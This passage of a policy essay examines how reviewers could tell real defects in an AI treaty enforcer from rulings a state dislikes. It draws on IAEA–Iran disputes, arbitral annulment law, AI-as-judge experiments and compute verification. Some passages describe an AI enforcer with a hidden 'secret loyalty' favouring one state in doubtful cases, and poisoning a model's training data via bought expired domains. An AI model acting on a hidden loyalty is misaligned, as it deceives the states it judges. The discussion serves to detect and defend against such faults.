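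Outsiders could check the complaint about unseen allegations against the correspondence, and if it is correct, the IAEA treated Iran unfairly on those points. The complaint about Israeli documents also has some merit. According to the Iranian reply, the IAEA used a single poor satellite image to support its view that containers had moved from Varamin to Turquzabad. That inference may be only as reliable as the intelligence that suggested it. The same doubt does not apply to the uranium particles, because the IAEA's own inspectors collected them and Iran did not deny that they were there.

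Iran said that saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites. It cited clues that its security services had recently found and promised to provide supporting documents later. In 2003 Iran had named a source, imported parts, that a laboratory could compare with the particles. This time it named no such source. The sabotage explanation isn't absurd, since Israel had been sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme for years, but no outside body appears to have tested it, and it is hard to see how one could until Iran says who did it and how.

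Soldier of the Pen's blog post *Iran response to IAEA Board report* (2025) says the charge that the IAEA's safeguards department had been politicised is unjustified, but that some of Iran's points seemed true. The blogger claims to have worked for the department for a long time.

Iran's charge of politicisation doesn't distinguish between the secretariat and the Board. The Board is political by design because its members are governments, and the four that sponsored the June resolution had their own quarrels with Iran. In the joint statement introducing it, which the British government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), they said that critical issues had been outstanding for more than six years. Those governments could have had political motives for acting in June and still have been right about the unanswered questions. To show that politics had corrupted the technical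 finding, Iran would need evidence that someone had altered the secretariat's analysis. In its reply, Iran cites only the choice of sources and the tone of the report.

A treaty enforcer could lose this division of labour if its finding triggered sanctions automatically. No Board would then stand between the technical judgement and the punishment, and the accused would direct every political complaint at the enforcer.

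In late June 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. It cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks on Iran, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iranian officials also accused the IAEA of having helped the attackers. In October Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told reporters that he vigorously rejected the accusation and that nobody could believe a report of his would trigger military action (The National, 2025). His reply does not fully answer the complaint, since a report can be used to justify an attack without causing it. But being used that way would not make the report inaccurate.

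A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In June the IAEA reported that its lack of access was a proliferation concern, but acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, warned the agency against turning a technical report into a "tool of political pressure", according to AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*.

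On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 23 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied any non-compliance and said that what the Board called non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. In a post that Capital FM quoted in *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*, Gharibabadi said that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution.

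The attacks cannot have caused the breach that the Board found on 12 June 2025, because the first strikes came a day later. The Board made that finding because Iran had not explained uranium traces that inspectors had spent years investigating. The attacks do help to explain the later dispute, in which Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not accounted for its enriched uranium. But the September resolution cites both the June 2025 finding and a June 2026 demand that Iran declare its remaining uranium and let inspectors verify it. This made it easier for Iran to blame the attacks for both disputes.

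The loss of access matters because the IAEA does not know how much of Iran's enriched uranium survived the 2025 attacks. Before the attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. The referral probably won't restore access, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

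### Whether Palantir's software produced the suspicion

After the June 2025 war, some commentators claimed that the IAEA's suspicion of Iran had come from AI software made by Palantir, an American data-analysis company that works for the US military. This is the closest of the charges in these disputes to a malfunction claim.

The software at issue is part of a system called MOSAIC. On completing the project, the IAEA (2018) described MOSAIC as a three-year, €41 million effort to modernise its safeguards department's computer systems. About 150 in-house professionals had developed more than 20 applications for planning inspections, processing states' declarations, storing documents and analysing information. These applications seem designed to support office work rather than to judge compliance automatically. The IAEA had previously collected tens of thousands of pieces of open-source information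 a year, and with MOSAIC it collected 140 million. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, by IAEA staff members Abazi and Coyne (2018), describes the change as a move from a 20-year-old mainframe to custom-built applications.

The announcement does not mention Palantir, but Bloomberg reported from IAEA documents in *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) that a Palantir tool was at the "analytical core" of MOSAIC. Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software to show inspectors the links between people, places and nuclear material. The tool helped the IAEA plan and justify unscheduled inspections, of which there had been 60 in Iran since early 2016. Andreas Persbo, who ran a London organisation that advised governments on verification, warned that such a system would produce a false result if it was given a false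 assumption without a proper qualifier.

There was a reasonable concern by 2018, and seven years later commentators turned it into an accusation. The Ron Paul Institute, an American organisation that opposes military intervention, published a commentary saying that the basis for the June 2025 resolution had "reportedly" come from the IAEA's software, and cited a blog called DD Geopolitics. In July, Klarenberg (2025) wrote in *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon* that there had been speculation about MOSAIC since the war began. He described it as a tool that Palantir had created, which is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's account of its in-house developers. In October, Mona Ali Khalil, a former senior legal officer at the IAEA, wrote in PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the IAEA's report, but her only evidence was the contract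 and Bloomberg's reporting. By March 2026, Byline Times, in *Outside the system* (2026), was stating as fact that Palantir had informed the assessments that led to the strikes.

Iranian officials do not seem to have made this accusation themselves. Their reply of 3 June objected to Israeli documents, photographs and the satellite image but did not mention MOSAIC or Palantir, though the theory had not yet spread. In August the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, Mohammad Eslami, still blamed a fake dossier from Israel, as Iran International reported in *Iran nuclear dispute entirely based on fabricated Israeli data, official says* (2025). Iran's envoy Gholamhossein Darzi did name Palantir before the Security Council, but he was complaining about Maven, a separate system that the American military uses to select targets, according to Tehran Times in *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026).

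Grossi has denied the claim. In November 2025 he told France 24 that "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines", as Iran International reported in *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025). A week earlier he had said that the agency uses AI tools to help filter and order its sources, but not to draw its conclusions, according to a machine-written summary of his press conference on Citizen Portal (2025).

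Grossi is an interested party, but the history of the sites supports him. The IAEA was already examining Lavisan-Shian in 2004, more than a decade before MOSAIC began. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named Turquzabad as a secret nuclear warehouse in a speech to the UN in September 2018, and inspectors took samples there in 2019. There were therefore grounds to suspect both sites without Palantir's software. No public document appears to link the software's output to a conclusion in Grossi's report.

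The software may still have helped inspectors sort the files that Israel supplied or decide which questions to pursue first, and only the IAEA's internal records could show how much that mattered. But even if a faulty program had sent inspectors to Turquzabad, it would not explain the uranium on their swabs. A bad reason for a search is not a material defect if the search finds sound physical evidence. The software would matter more where the IAEA had to interpret ambiguous information, as with the containers from Varamin.

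Defenders of an AI enforcer could not give Grossi's answer, because a machine would have made the finding. They would have to show from the machine's record how it reached that finding.

### Why these cases cannot give a base rate

In all four disputes, as with State A, the accused government or its ally had an obvious reason to discredit the investigators, whether or not its complaints were sound. Iraq was largely right about the spying, and Iran was probably right in 2003 about most of the particles. In 2017, Russia and Syria found real gaps in the JIM's work but did not overturn its conclusion.

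The number of past accusations that count as true depends on how they are worded, so it is an unreliable starting estimate for claims against an enforcer. Iraq's complaints, for example, combined elements of a true accusation, that UNSCOM's cameras served American intelligence, with elements of a false one, that UNSCOM invented Iraq's weapons. A review body should split such a complaint into separate claims before it decides any of them.

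Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a proven scandal is more likely to make news than a false accusation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states make 1,000 accusations against inspectors and 50 are true. If 40% of the true accusations and 2% of the false ones become famous, there will be 20 famous true accusations and 19 famous false ones. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that about half of all accusations are true, when the real figure is 5%. Adding another well-known scandal, such as the Croatia–Slovenia border arbitration, in which an arbitrator secretly conferred with one side, would make the estimate even less accurate.

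The record is also biased in the other direction. If Gellman's sources had kept quiet, Iraq's charge would probably still look like a dictator's excuse. Other true accusations may look that way today because nobody leaked the evidence, and some defects may have harmed states that never noticed them. The IAEA carried out more than 2,000 inspections in 2017 alone, and hardly any led to a public dispute that could help show how often inspectors are wrong.

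The operators of an enforcer could collect better figures from the start. They would need to record every malfunction claim, including those a state quietly dropped, and have outsiders examine a random sample of uncontested findings.

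## Telling a defect from a decision the accused dislikes

Once a review body has split a state's complaint into separate claims, it needs to know what evidence would support each one. State A could blame the finding about its data centre on false or planted input, a software or hardware failure, a misreading of the treaty, unequal treatment of states, or misalignment. These faults leave different kinds of evidence, and some leave almost none. A misreading is especially hard to distinguish from a decision that A dislikes.

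### What each fault would look like

Suppose the enforcer relies on electricity records that show A's building drawing 90 megawatts day and night. If someone falsified the records, the enforcer's reasoning could still be flawless, so studying it would not expose the forgery. Reviewers would have to compare the records with sources the forger did not control, such as satellite heat readings or the capacity of the local substation. If the substation can deliver only 20 megawatts, the records are false. If the other sources agree with the records, this part of the finding is probably sound.

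Someone could also plant false information earlier, in the enforcer's training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that a panelist cited work by Google researchers on this kind of attack. For as little as $60, an attacker could buy expired web domains and fill them with poisoned photos, which might be enough to plant a false fact in a model's output. The file on A would contain no trace of this, but reviewers could look for statements in the finding that have no source in the file, such as a claim that A's building once belonged to a weapons laboratory.

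A software or hardware failure would usually appear as a step that does not follow from the one before. If the record lists 6,000 chips and the next line uses 12,000, an engineer can find the error by redoing the calculation. If a rerun on another machine gives the same answer, a temporary hardware fault, such as a corrupted memory cell, is unlikely, but a programming error is still possible because it would recur on every machine.

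In a misreading, the enforcer has the facts and calculations right, but the treaty does not support its conclusion. Suppose the treaty exempts weather forecasting by "any operator", and the enforcer applies the exemption only to government agencies. To check for this, the review body could give the agreed facts and the text to several treaty lawyers who work separately and do not know which state is involved or what the enforcer decided. If nearly all of them disagree with the enforcer's reading, it has probably misread the treaty. If they split, A has probably lost an argument that could have gone either way.

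Reviewers can detect unequal treatment only by comparison. They could change the name on the file from State A to State B, change nothing else and run the enforcer again. If it clears B on the same evidence, the name made the difference. That difference may be justified, because the treaty may give B a later deadline, or A's history of hidden sites may be a good reason to doubt its declarations. The reviewers would have to give B the same deadline and history before they could conclude that the enforcer was biased. The enforcer might also judge every file fairly but search A's territory ten times as hard as anyone else's. That would be unfair to A, but it would not make the findings against A false, and the remedy would be to search the other states properly.

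Misalignment is the hardest fault to observe. An enforcer with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one party, could handle easy cases correctly and favour B only in doubtful ones. No single finding would show this, but a series might. Suppose B had an interest in 40 past cases that independent lawyers consider evenly balanced. A neutral enforcer would favour B in about 20 of them, and would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of favouring B in 31 or more. If the enforcer had favoured B in 31, that would justify an investigation but would not prove a secret loyalty, since an accidental bias from the training data could produce the same pattern. An enforcer that betrayed A just once, in the case that mattered most, would leave no pattern, so reviewers would also need to audit the system itself.

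Even a misaligned enforcer could be right about A, and inspectors could confirm the accusation by finding the forbidden model and its training logs in the building.

### Invalid decisions and wrong ones

Arbitration between states has long had rules for separating an invalid decision from one that the loser considers wrong. The International Law Commission's *Model Rules on Arbitral Procedure* (1958), drafted by a United Nations body of legal experts, allow a state to challenge the validity of an award (a tribunal's decision) on four grounds:

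- The tribunal exceeded its powers.
- A member of the tribunal was corrupt.
- The tribunal gave no reasons or seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure.
- The agreement to arbitrate was itself void.

A mistake about the facts or the law is not a ground for annulment. The rules bind only states that have agreed to use them, but the ICSID Convention of 1965, a later treaty with many members, takes a similar approach. It lets foreign investors take states to arbitration. Under Article 52, either side can seek annulment of the award if the tribunal was improperly constituted, manifestly exceeded its powers, included a corrupt member, seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure or failed to state its reasons. Three people who did not sit on the tribunal decide the request.

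The Model Rules also provide for mistakes that leave an award valid. The tribunal can correct arithmetical and clerical errors within a month of the award. Either party can ask for a revision if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the tribunal knew, unless it was negligent in not knowing. Together, these rules cover most of the faults that A could allege, though some of those faults fit loosely.

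| Alleged fault | Nearest remedy in the Model Rules | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| False or planted input | Revision for a decisive new fact | Six months from discovery, ten years at most |
| Software or hardware failure | Correction of an arithmetical or similar error | One month from the award |
| Misreading of the treaty | Annulment for excess of powers, in extreme cases | Six months from the award |
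| Unequal treatment | Annulment for a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure | Six months from the award |
| Misalignment or secret loyalty | Annulment for corruption | Six months from discovery, ten years at most |

The time limits would need changing for an enforcer. A programming error can stay hidden for much longer than a month, and unequal treatment might emerge only after dozens of findings. For both, the time limit should run from when someone discovers the fault. The condition on revision is worth keeping, because it would stop A from hiding proof that its building is a weather centre and producing it only after losing.

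Under the Model Rules, different bodies also handle different problems. A request for revision goes to the original tribunal if possible, since a missing fact does not make the tribunal untrustworthy. A challenge to the validity of the award goes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), unless the parties agree on another tribunal within three months. If the ICJ annuls the award, a new tribunal hears the dispute. Similarly, an enforcer could decide A's case again after reviewers corrected a false electricity record, but not after they found evidence of a secret loyalty.

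The ICJ has twice had to decide whether an arbitral award was invalid or the state challenging it just disliked the result. In 1906 the King of Spain, acting as arbitrator, drew the boundary between Honduras and Nicaragua. Nicaragua began to dispute the award in 1912, and Honduras eventually took the matter to the ICJ. Nicaragua argued that the king's appointment had been irregular, that he had exceeded his powers and made essential errors, and that he had given inadequate reasons. The Court ruled for Honduras in 1960 by 14 votes to 1. It said that it was not a court of appeal and could not consider whether the king's decision was right, and that weighing the evidence had been his job.

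Nicaragua had weakened its case by accepting the award at first. Its president had sent his Honduran counterpart a telegram of congratulations. The same principle would make it harder for A to call a finding void after accepting it and enjoying a reduced sanction for years. But a state should not lose its claim by accepting a finding before it could have known about the defect.

The award in *Guinea-Bissau v. Senegal* was easier to criticise. The two countries had asked three arbitrators whether a 1960 agreement on their sea boundary, made by the colonial powers Portugal and France, still bound them. If it did not, the arbitrators were to draw the boundary themselves. In 1989 two of the three answered that the agreement was binding, but only for the kinds of waters it mentioned. Those did not include the exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles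 from shore. The tribunal drew no boundary for that zone. Its president voted with the majority, but added a declaration saying he would have preferred an answer that allowed the tribunal to draw one.

Guinea-Bissau argued that the president's declaration had destroyed the tribunal's majority, that the tribunal had not justified its refusal to draw the line, and that it had failed to do what the parties had asked. The ICJ rejected all three arguments in 1991. It held that the president's vote counted whatever he wrote afterwards, that the reasons were brief but sufficient, and that the tribunal had not manifestly exceeded its powers or failed to use them. The Court criticised the structure of the award, which had left part of the dispute unresolved, but still held the award valid.

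An AI treaty should be stricter than the ICJ about facts and calculations. Two states that choose an arbitrator to settle one boundary accept the risk that he will make a mistake, whereas a programming error in an enforcer could affect every state it judges. Reviewers should therefore be free to correct the enforcer's facts and calculations, but much slower to replace its interpretation of the treaty with their own. Otherwise, every accused state could get a second hearing on what the treaty means by calling the first interpretation a malfunction.

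The requirement to give reasons would also protect states less from an AI enforcer than from a human tribunal. In 1989 an ICSID committee, ruling on the company MINE's dispute with Guinea, said that a reader must be able to follow the tribunal's reasoning from one point to the next, and that contradictory reasons are not enough. AI models easily produce reasons that a reader can follow, but the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes the law professor Eric Posner as warning that these may not be the real reasons for the models' decisions.

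Contradictory reasons may still reveal a fault. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested AI models as judges of factual claims, including some with conflicting evidence. The models could have returned a verdict that reflected the conflict, but they often gave a one-sided one. In one condition, each model first had to list the evidence on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed opposing items in 18 of the 27 cases where it gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. If the record on A listed evidence of weather forecasting and the finding didn't address it, reviewers would have good reason to look more closely.

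### Why A cannot declare the finding void

If A could rule on its own malfunction claim, it would comply only with findings it accepted. The same problem arose when the Council of the League of Nations had to settle, by unanimous vote, a dispute between Britain and Turkey over the frontier of Iraq. In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, advised that the two parties' votes should not count towards unanimity, because nobody can be judge in their own suit.

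The principle also rules out the enforcer's builder and operator, because they have a stake in the outcome. A draft quoted in an early United Nations record of the commission's discussions would have required any party challenging an award to propose a new arbitrator or tribunal. Under a similar rule, A could reject the enforcer's judgement but would have to propose another judge.

A might go further and argue that a broken enforcer entitles it to suspend or leave the treaty. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, A would have to notify the other parties of what it proposed to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objected, A could go ahead. Otherwise, the parties would have to seek a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.

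If the parties have found no solution twelve months after the objection, Article 66 lets any of them start conciliation before a commission, which has another twelve months to issue a non-binding report. One party alone can take the dispute to the ICJ only if it concerns a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no treaty may depart from it, such as the ban on genocide. A dispute over a faulty enforcer would almost never qualify.

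Article 65 grew out of draft Article 62 in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). The commission explained in its commentary that whether such a claim is justified nearly always depends on facts that the parties may dispute. It wanted safeguards to keep a state from arbitrarily claiming that a treaty was void or suspended, as a pretext for escaping an inconvenient obligation. But it did not propose compulsory adjudication, because too few governments would have accepted it. The diplomatic conference that adopted the convention in 1969 added Article 66.

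Article 65 also lets a state give its notice in answer to another party's accusation. The drafters evidently did not think a claim was false merely because the accused made it late. An AI treaty could copy this rule, along with the requirements for written notice and reasons and the right of others to object, but it would need a much shorter timetable. A dispute that used all the time the existing procedure allows could last more than two years and end in advice, while a forbidden training run might take a few months.

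### A reading that nobody expected

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that their words are clear in ordinary cases but uncertain at the edges. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment that uses the example of a rule banning shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes has broken the text of the rule but has not defeated its purpose.

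The compute treaty would have similar gaps. Suppose it caps the "computing power used to train a model" at 100 units, and nobody who wrote it considered whether that includes computing power used to make training material. A spends 80 units adjusting its model and another 40 running an older model that writes practice problems for the new one. The enforcer counts both and reports 120 units. A protests that everyone understood training to mean only the first 80. The ordinary meaning of "train" gives A a fair argument, but the purpose of the cap supports the enforcer, since the practice problems may make the new model more powerful.

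Unless reviewers have evidence beyond surprise at the ruling, this is a decision A dislikes rather than a defect. They can check, for example, whether the enforcer applies the same reading when it favours the accused. Suppose another clause compensates states for computing power they used for training before the treaty began. If the enforcer includes practice problems when it counts A's usage against the cap but leaves them out when it calculates A's compensation, it may be choosing whichever reading hurts A.

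Reviewers could also reword the clause without changing its meaning and check whether the finding stays the same. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi ran a similar test on GPT-4.1, using 2,000 rephrasings of legal questions in each of five scenarios. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalysed his results and calculated that the model's verdict flipped in at most 1.8% of rephrasings in one scenario and 3.0% in another. The figure was 2–9% in a third scenario, and 28–52% and 31–47% in the last two. All five scenarios came from highly contested appeals, so the figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary cases. If the finding against A flipped in 40% of rewordings that kept the clause's meaning, it would depend on arbitrary choices of wording, and a human panel should decide the question. A stable finding could still be wrong, because a model can misread a clause in the same way every time.

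If the reading against A passes these checks, the review body should reject the malfunction claim. It could still reduce the sanction, since A had no warning that practice problems would count. The treaty parties could also agree on a different interpretation for the future without pretending that the enforcer had malfunctioned. Any later interpreter would have to take that agreement into account under the Vienna Convention.

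### How AI models decide legal cases

Experiments with AI models give some idea of which readings are likely to surprise governments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Across four versions, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, much like the law students who had taken part in the same experiment. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that an AI model drafted and Posner and Saran edited, adds that GPT-4o dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant even when instructed to consider it.

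Posner and Saran followed this with *Silicon Formalism*, which used a newer model and a more ordinary problem. As the French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes it, a court had to choose which state's law governed a car accident. The researchers varied where the accident happened, which side was more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a rigid rule or a flexible standard. Wyoming's rule applied the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota's standard applied the law of the state with the more significant relationship to the case. According to the Czech trade article *AI jako soudce*, in Computertrends, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

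These scores depend on what counts as correct. For South Dakota, the researchers assumed that the standard required the law of the state where both drivers lived. They marked a judge wrong for weighing the circumstances differently, though a flexible standard arguably invites judges to do that. The results are therefore better evidence that new models can apply a clear rule than that they can settle an unclear one.

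In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models instructed to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules, while human participants balanced the two. Asking the models to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people, and their decisions varied much less.

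If state A exceeded the cap by 1% for an hour while testing a new meter, an enforcer told to apply the treaty's text might find a breach where a human tribunal would let the matter go. A would call that a malfunction, but some parties may have wanted an enforcer because it would not make exceptions. The enforcer's instructions could decide such a case, so all parties should approve them and any later changes. An enforcer whose rulings vary little is more likely to treat states equally, but an unwise reading would affect every state in the same position.

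More recent models seem to follow human courts more closely. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on 128 of them. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment and two faulty ones, one that applied the statute rigidly without regard to the circumstances and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers then measured which of the three each model's answer was closest to. GPT-5.6 was closest to the court's judgment in 120 cases, to the rigid one in seven and to the unsupported one in one. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, was closest to the court's judgment in only 70 cases and to the unsupported one in 39.

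GPT-5.6's eight misses fit the earlier results but are too few to prove that strong models usually err by being too rigid. The researchers changed the names in the cases, but public reports of them may still have been in the models' training data. None of these experiments involved a compute treaty or a powerful government trying to mislead the judge.

A review body should also be wary of using a second AI model to check the first one's legal reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% on knowledge questions with retrieved documents, but the models' legal reasoning in the written judgments was accurate less than 40% of the time. The examiners commented that the writing "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another model graded the judgments, its marks differed substantially from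 the human examiners' marks. Newer models may do better, but it would be reckless to assume so without testing them on treaty disputes.

### Agreeing on the answers in advance

The treaty parties could settle many arguments about interpretation before anyone is accused by writing detailed examples of state conduct and agreeing on the right answer to each. One case might involve a training run that pauses for a month and resumes. Another might involve practice problems written by an older model. The enforcer would have to pass a test on these cases before it began work and again after every update.

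The main advantage is that A would negotiate over the practice problems before knowing whether it or a rival would later rely on them, so it would have some reason to prefer a sensible answer. A would have strong evidence of a misreading if the enforcer later contradicted the agreed answer, but could hardly call the reading a malfunction if the enforcer followed it.

The parties could borrow an idea from Tu and colleagues and also write down the likely wrong answers, explaining where each goes wrong. Some cases should have "unclear" as the right answer, since models that are free to report conflicting evidence often fail to do so. The parties should also keep some of the cases sealed. A developer who had seen every case could train the enforcer to repeat the answers, and it would then pass the test without being able to handle a slightly different case.

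Governments will not agree on every answer, and finding the disagreements early would be useful. If they split evenly over whether practice problems count, they can amend the text. If they can't agree on an amendment, they can at least reserve the question for a human panel, since leaving it to the enforcer would amount to letting its developer decide.

A perfect score on reference cases would not rule out errors. For example, if an enforcer answered all 200 reference cases correctly and future cases resembled them, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 15 wrong findings in every 1,000. If future cases were different, this limit would not apply.

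A new dispute may also resemble none of the reference cases, or resemble two that the parties decided differently. Suppose the parties agreed that buying a finished set of training data does not count towards the cap, but that a final round of adjustments to a model does. A's practice problems are training data, as in the first case, but A used its own chips to improve its own model, as in the second. The enforcer cannot use the reference cases to decide which similarity matters, because that is what the parties dispute.

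AI models may be good at guessing what the parties would have agreed. The blogger profhoffman, in *Contract MadLibs*, reports an experiment in which people and models read contracts with one term hidden and chose it from four options. Lay readers were right about half the time and the models nearly nine times in ten. But commercial contracts often repeat standard terms that a model has seen before, while a compute treaty would have few predecessors. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also dispute that consulting a model makes legal interpretation objective. A model's guess might help a human panel, but it should not bind A as if the parties had agreed to it.

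For a dispute outside the reference cases, the treaty could require the enforcer to report the facts and leave the interpretation to people. But A could design a training run to be unlike any reference case, and it has an interest in saying that its conduct was unprecedented. Independent lawyers who do not know which state is involved should therefore decide whether a reference case applies.

The treaty could also let states ask for a ruling before they act, as some tax authorities let companies do. If A had asked whether practice problems counted and received no answer, it would have a good case for leniency. But if A's own officials had written memos doubting that the run was legal and A had gone ahead without asking, it should bear the risk of an unfavourable reading. Either way, the parties could add the case and its answer to the reference set, so that the next state would find it harder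 to claim surprise.

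## Checking the contested finding

Reviewers can settle many malfunction claims by finding out whether the breach happened, without examining the enforcer. Rerunning the enforcer is useful when other evidence is limited or when the dispute is about a calculation.

### Evidence that does not come from the enforcer

Election officials have a similar problem, because nobody can prove that a voting machine's software is free of errors. In 2006 the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed that voting systems should be "software-independent", meaning that an unnoticed software fault cannot change the winner without leaving detectable traces.

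*SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes two failures that show the difference this makes. In June 2006, misconfigured scanners in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, miscounted absentee ballots in every contest and gave the wrong winner in two. Officials corrected the results by counting the paper ballots by hand. In 2004, a programming error in the voting machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, lost more than 4,000 votes, which nobody could recover.

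Paper ballots help only if someone checks them. A risk-limiting audit can do this without counting every ballot. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) defines it as an audit that has at least a set chance, such as 95%, of correcting the result if the reported winner is wrong, and that never overturns a correct result. Auditors usually draw ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots.

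Suppose a machine reports that one candidate beat another by 60% to 40%. In one common method, the auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.2 (60 divided by 50, the share in a tie) for each ballot they draw for the reported winner, and by 0.8 (40 divided by 50) for each ballot for the loser. They stop when the score reaches 20, which limits the risk of confirming a wrong winner to 5%. If the machine was right, this takes about 150 ballots on average, even in an election with millions of voters. If the machine reported 51% to 49%, it takes about 15,000.

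The size of the reported breach would matter in a treaty dispute too. If the cap were 100 units of computing power and the enforcer reported 500, rough evidence could confirm the breach. If it reported 103, inspectors would need very precise measurements and might never get them.

An audit also relies on the paper ballots being complete and genuine, so Bernhard and colleagues want officials to check first how the ballots were stored and who could have changed them. Reviewers would have to make the same checks on A's building and records, particularly if A had several weeks to clear the site.

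Chemical weapons inspectors protect laboratory results from accusations of bias in several ways. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate. When the OPCW sends samples away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must test them. Laboratories earn that designation by doing well in repeated proficiency tests. The OPCW also sends control samples whose contents it knows, so it is likely to catch a careless or dishonest laboratory.

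A control sample has itself led to an accusation. After the March 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical agent from the one Britain had named. The OPCW replied that it had put an ingredient of BZ into a control sample unrelated to the samples from Salisbury. Inspectors could answer such a charge more easily if they sealed a list of the controls before the tests and opened it in front of all parties afterward.

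At A's data centre, inspectors could copy the storage drives, leave one sealed copy with A and send others to laboratories in two countries. They could add control drives from machines used only for weather forecasting. If both laboratories found fragments of the forbidden model on A's drives and nothing on the controls, A could hardly blame one biased analyst. A could still say that someone had planted the fragments before the inspectors arrived, since every copy would then contain them, so the inspectors would also have to show where the fragments came from.

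### Inspecting the data centre

Inspectors could also count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that data centres keep a record of what their chips do. A state could then show that it complied by accounting for enough of the chips' time that too little was left for a forbidden training run.

Suppose the enforcer reports 150 units against the cap of 100. Inspectors calculate that the chips in the building could have supplied at most 80, even running constantly. The finding is therefore false unless A removed some chips or spread the training over several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider training across several sites a serious problem, because advances in distributed training could let many small data centres act as one.

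Now suppose the chips could have supplied 300 units, and A's register shows that 220 of them went on weather forecasts, leaving 80 for other work. A can have exceeded the 100-unit cap only if more than 20 of the 220 units, or about 9%, were falsely recorded. Reviewers can check for this by rerunning some of the forecasts. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that if a share p of the records is false and reviewers check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 9%, 32 reruns give a 95% chance, however many forecasts A ran. This assumes that reviewers pick jobs in proportion to the computing power they used and that a rerun always exposes a false entry.

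Power records are weaker evidence. They might show that the building never drew enough electricity for the alleged run. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use them to tell one kind of computing from another when a well-resourced state was trying to disguise its work. They expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be more effective.

The history of nuclear inspections is fairly encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. The strongest inspection system of each kind had no known major failure, although there were few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier nonproliferation system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. A's data centre is a secret site, so inspectors would need the right to enter undeclared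 sites quickly.

If the inspectors confirm that A exceeded the cap, the finding was correct and A's malfunction claim fails as a defence, but the size of the breach may remain in doubt. If the enforcer reported 500 units and the inspectors can prove only 130, a sanction scaled to 500 would be too heavy. Reviewers should still investigate the alleged bug, because it could produce false findings against other states.

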